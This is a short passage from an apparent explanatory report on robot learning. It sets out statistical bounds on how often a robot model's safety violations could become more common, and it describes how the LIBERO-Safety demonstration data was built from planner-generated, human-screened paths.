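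The robot also made a new selection after every five steps, up to 40 times per attempt. The limit of 75 applies to a single selection, so the limit for a whole attempt can be as high as 75^40, which is too large to be useful. The base rate gives a much lower limit, because violations that occur in 10.3% of attempts can't become more than 9.7 times as common.

The demonstrations used to train the robot model are even further from ordinary human behaviour than those in Carey's tests. In *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people specified a few key positions for the robot's hand, and a planning program worked out a collision-free path between them. The program made 500 candidate paths for each of 40 tasks, and people screened these 20,000 paths down to 19,664. The researchers also left the hardest level of each type of task out of the training data.

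All the training examples were therefore meant to be safe, and the 10.3% of attempts with violations were mostly the model's mistakes. The data contains no examples of people taking risks to save time, such as a hurried worker reaching past a colleague's hand to save two seconds.
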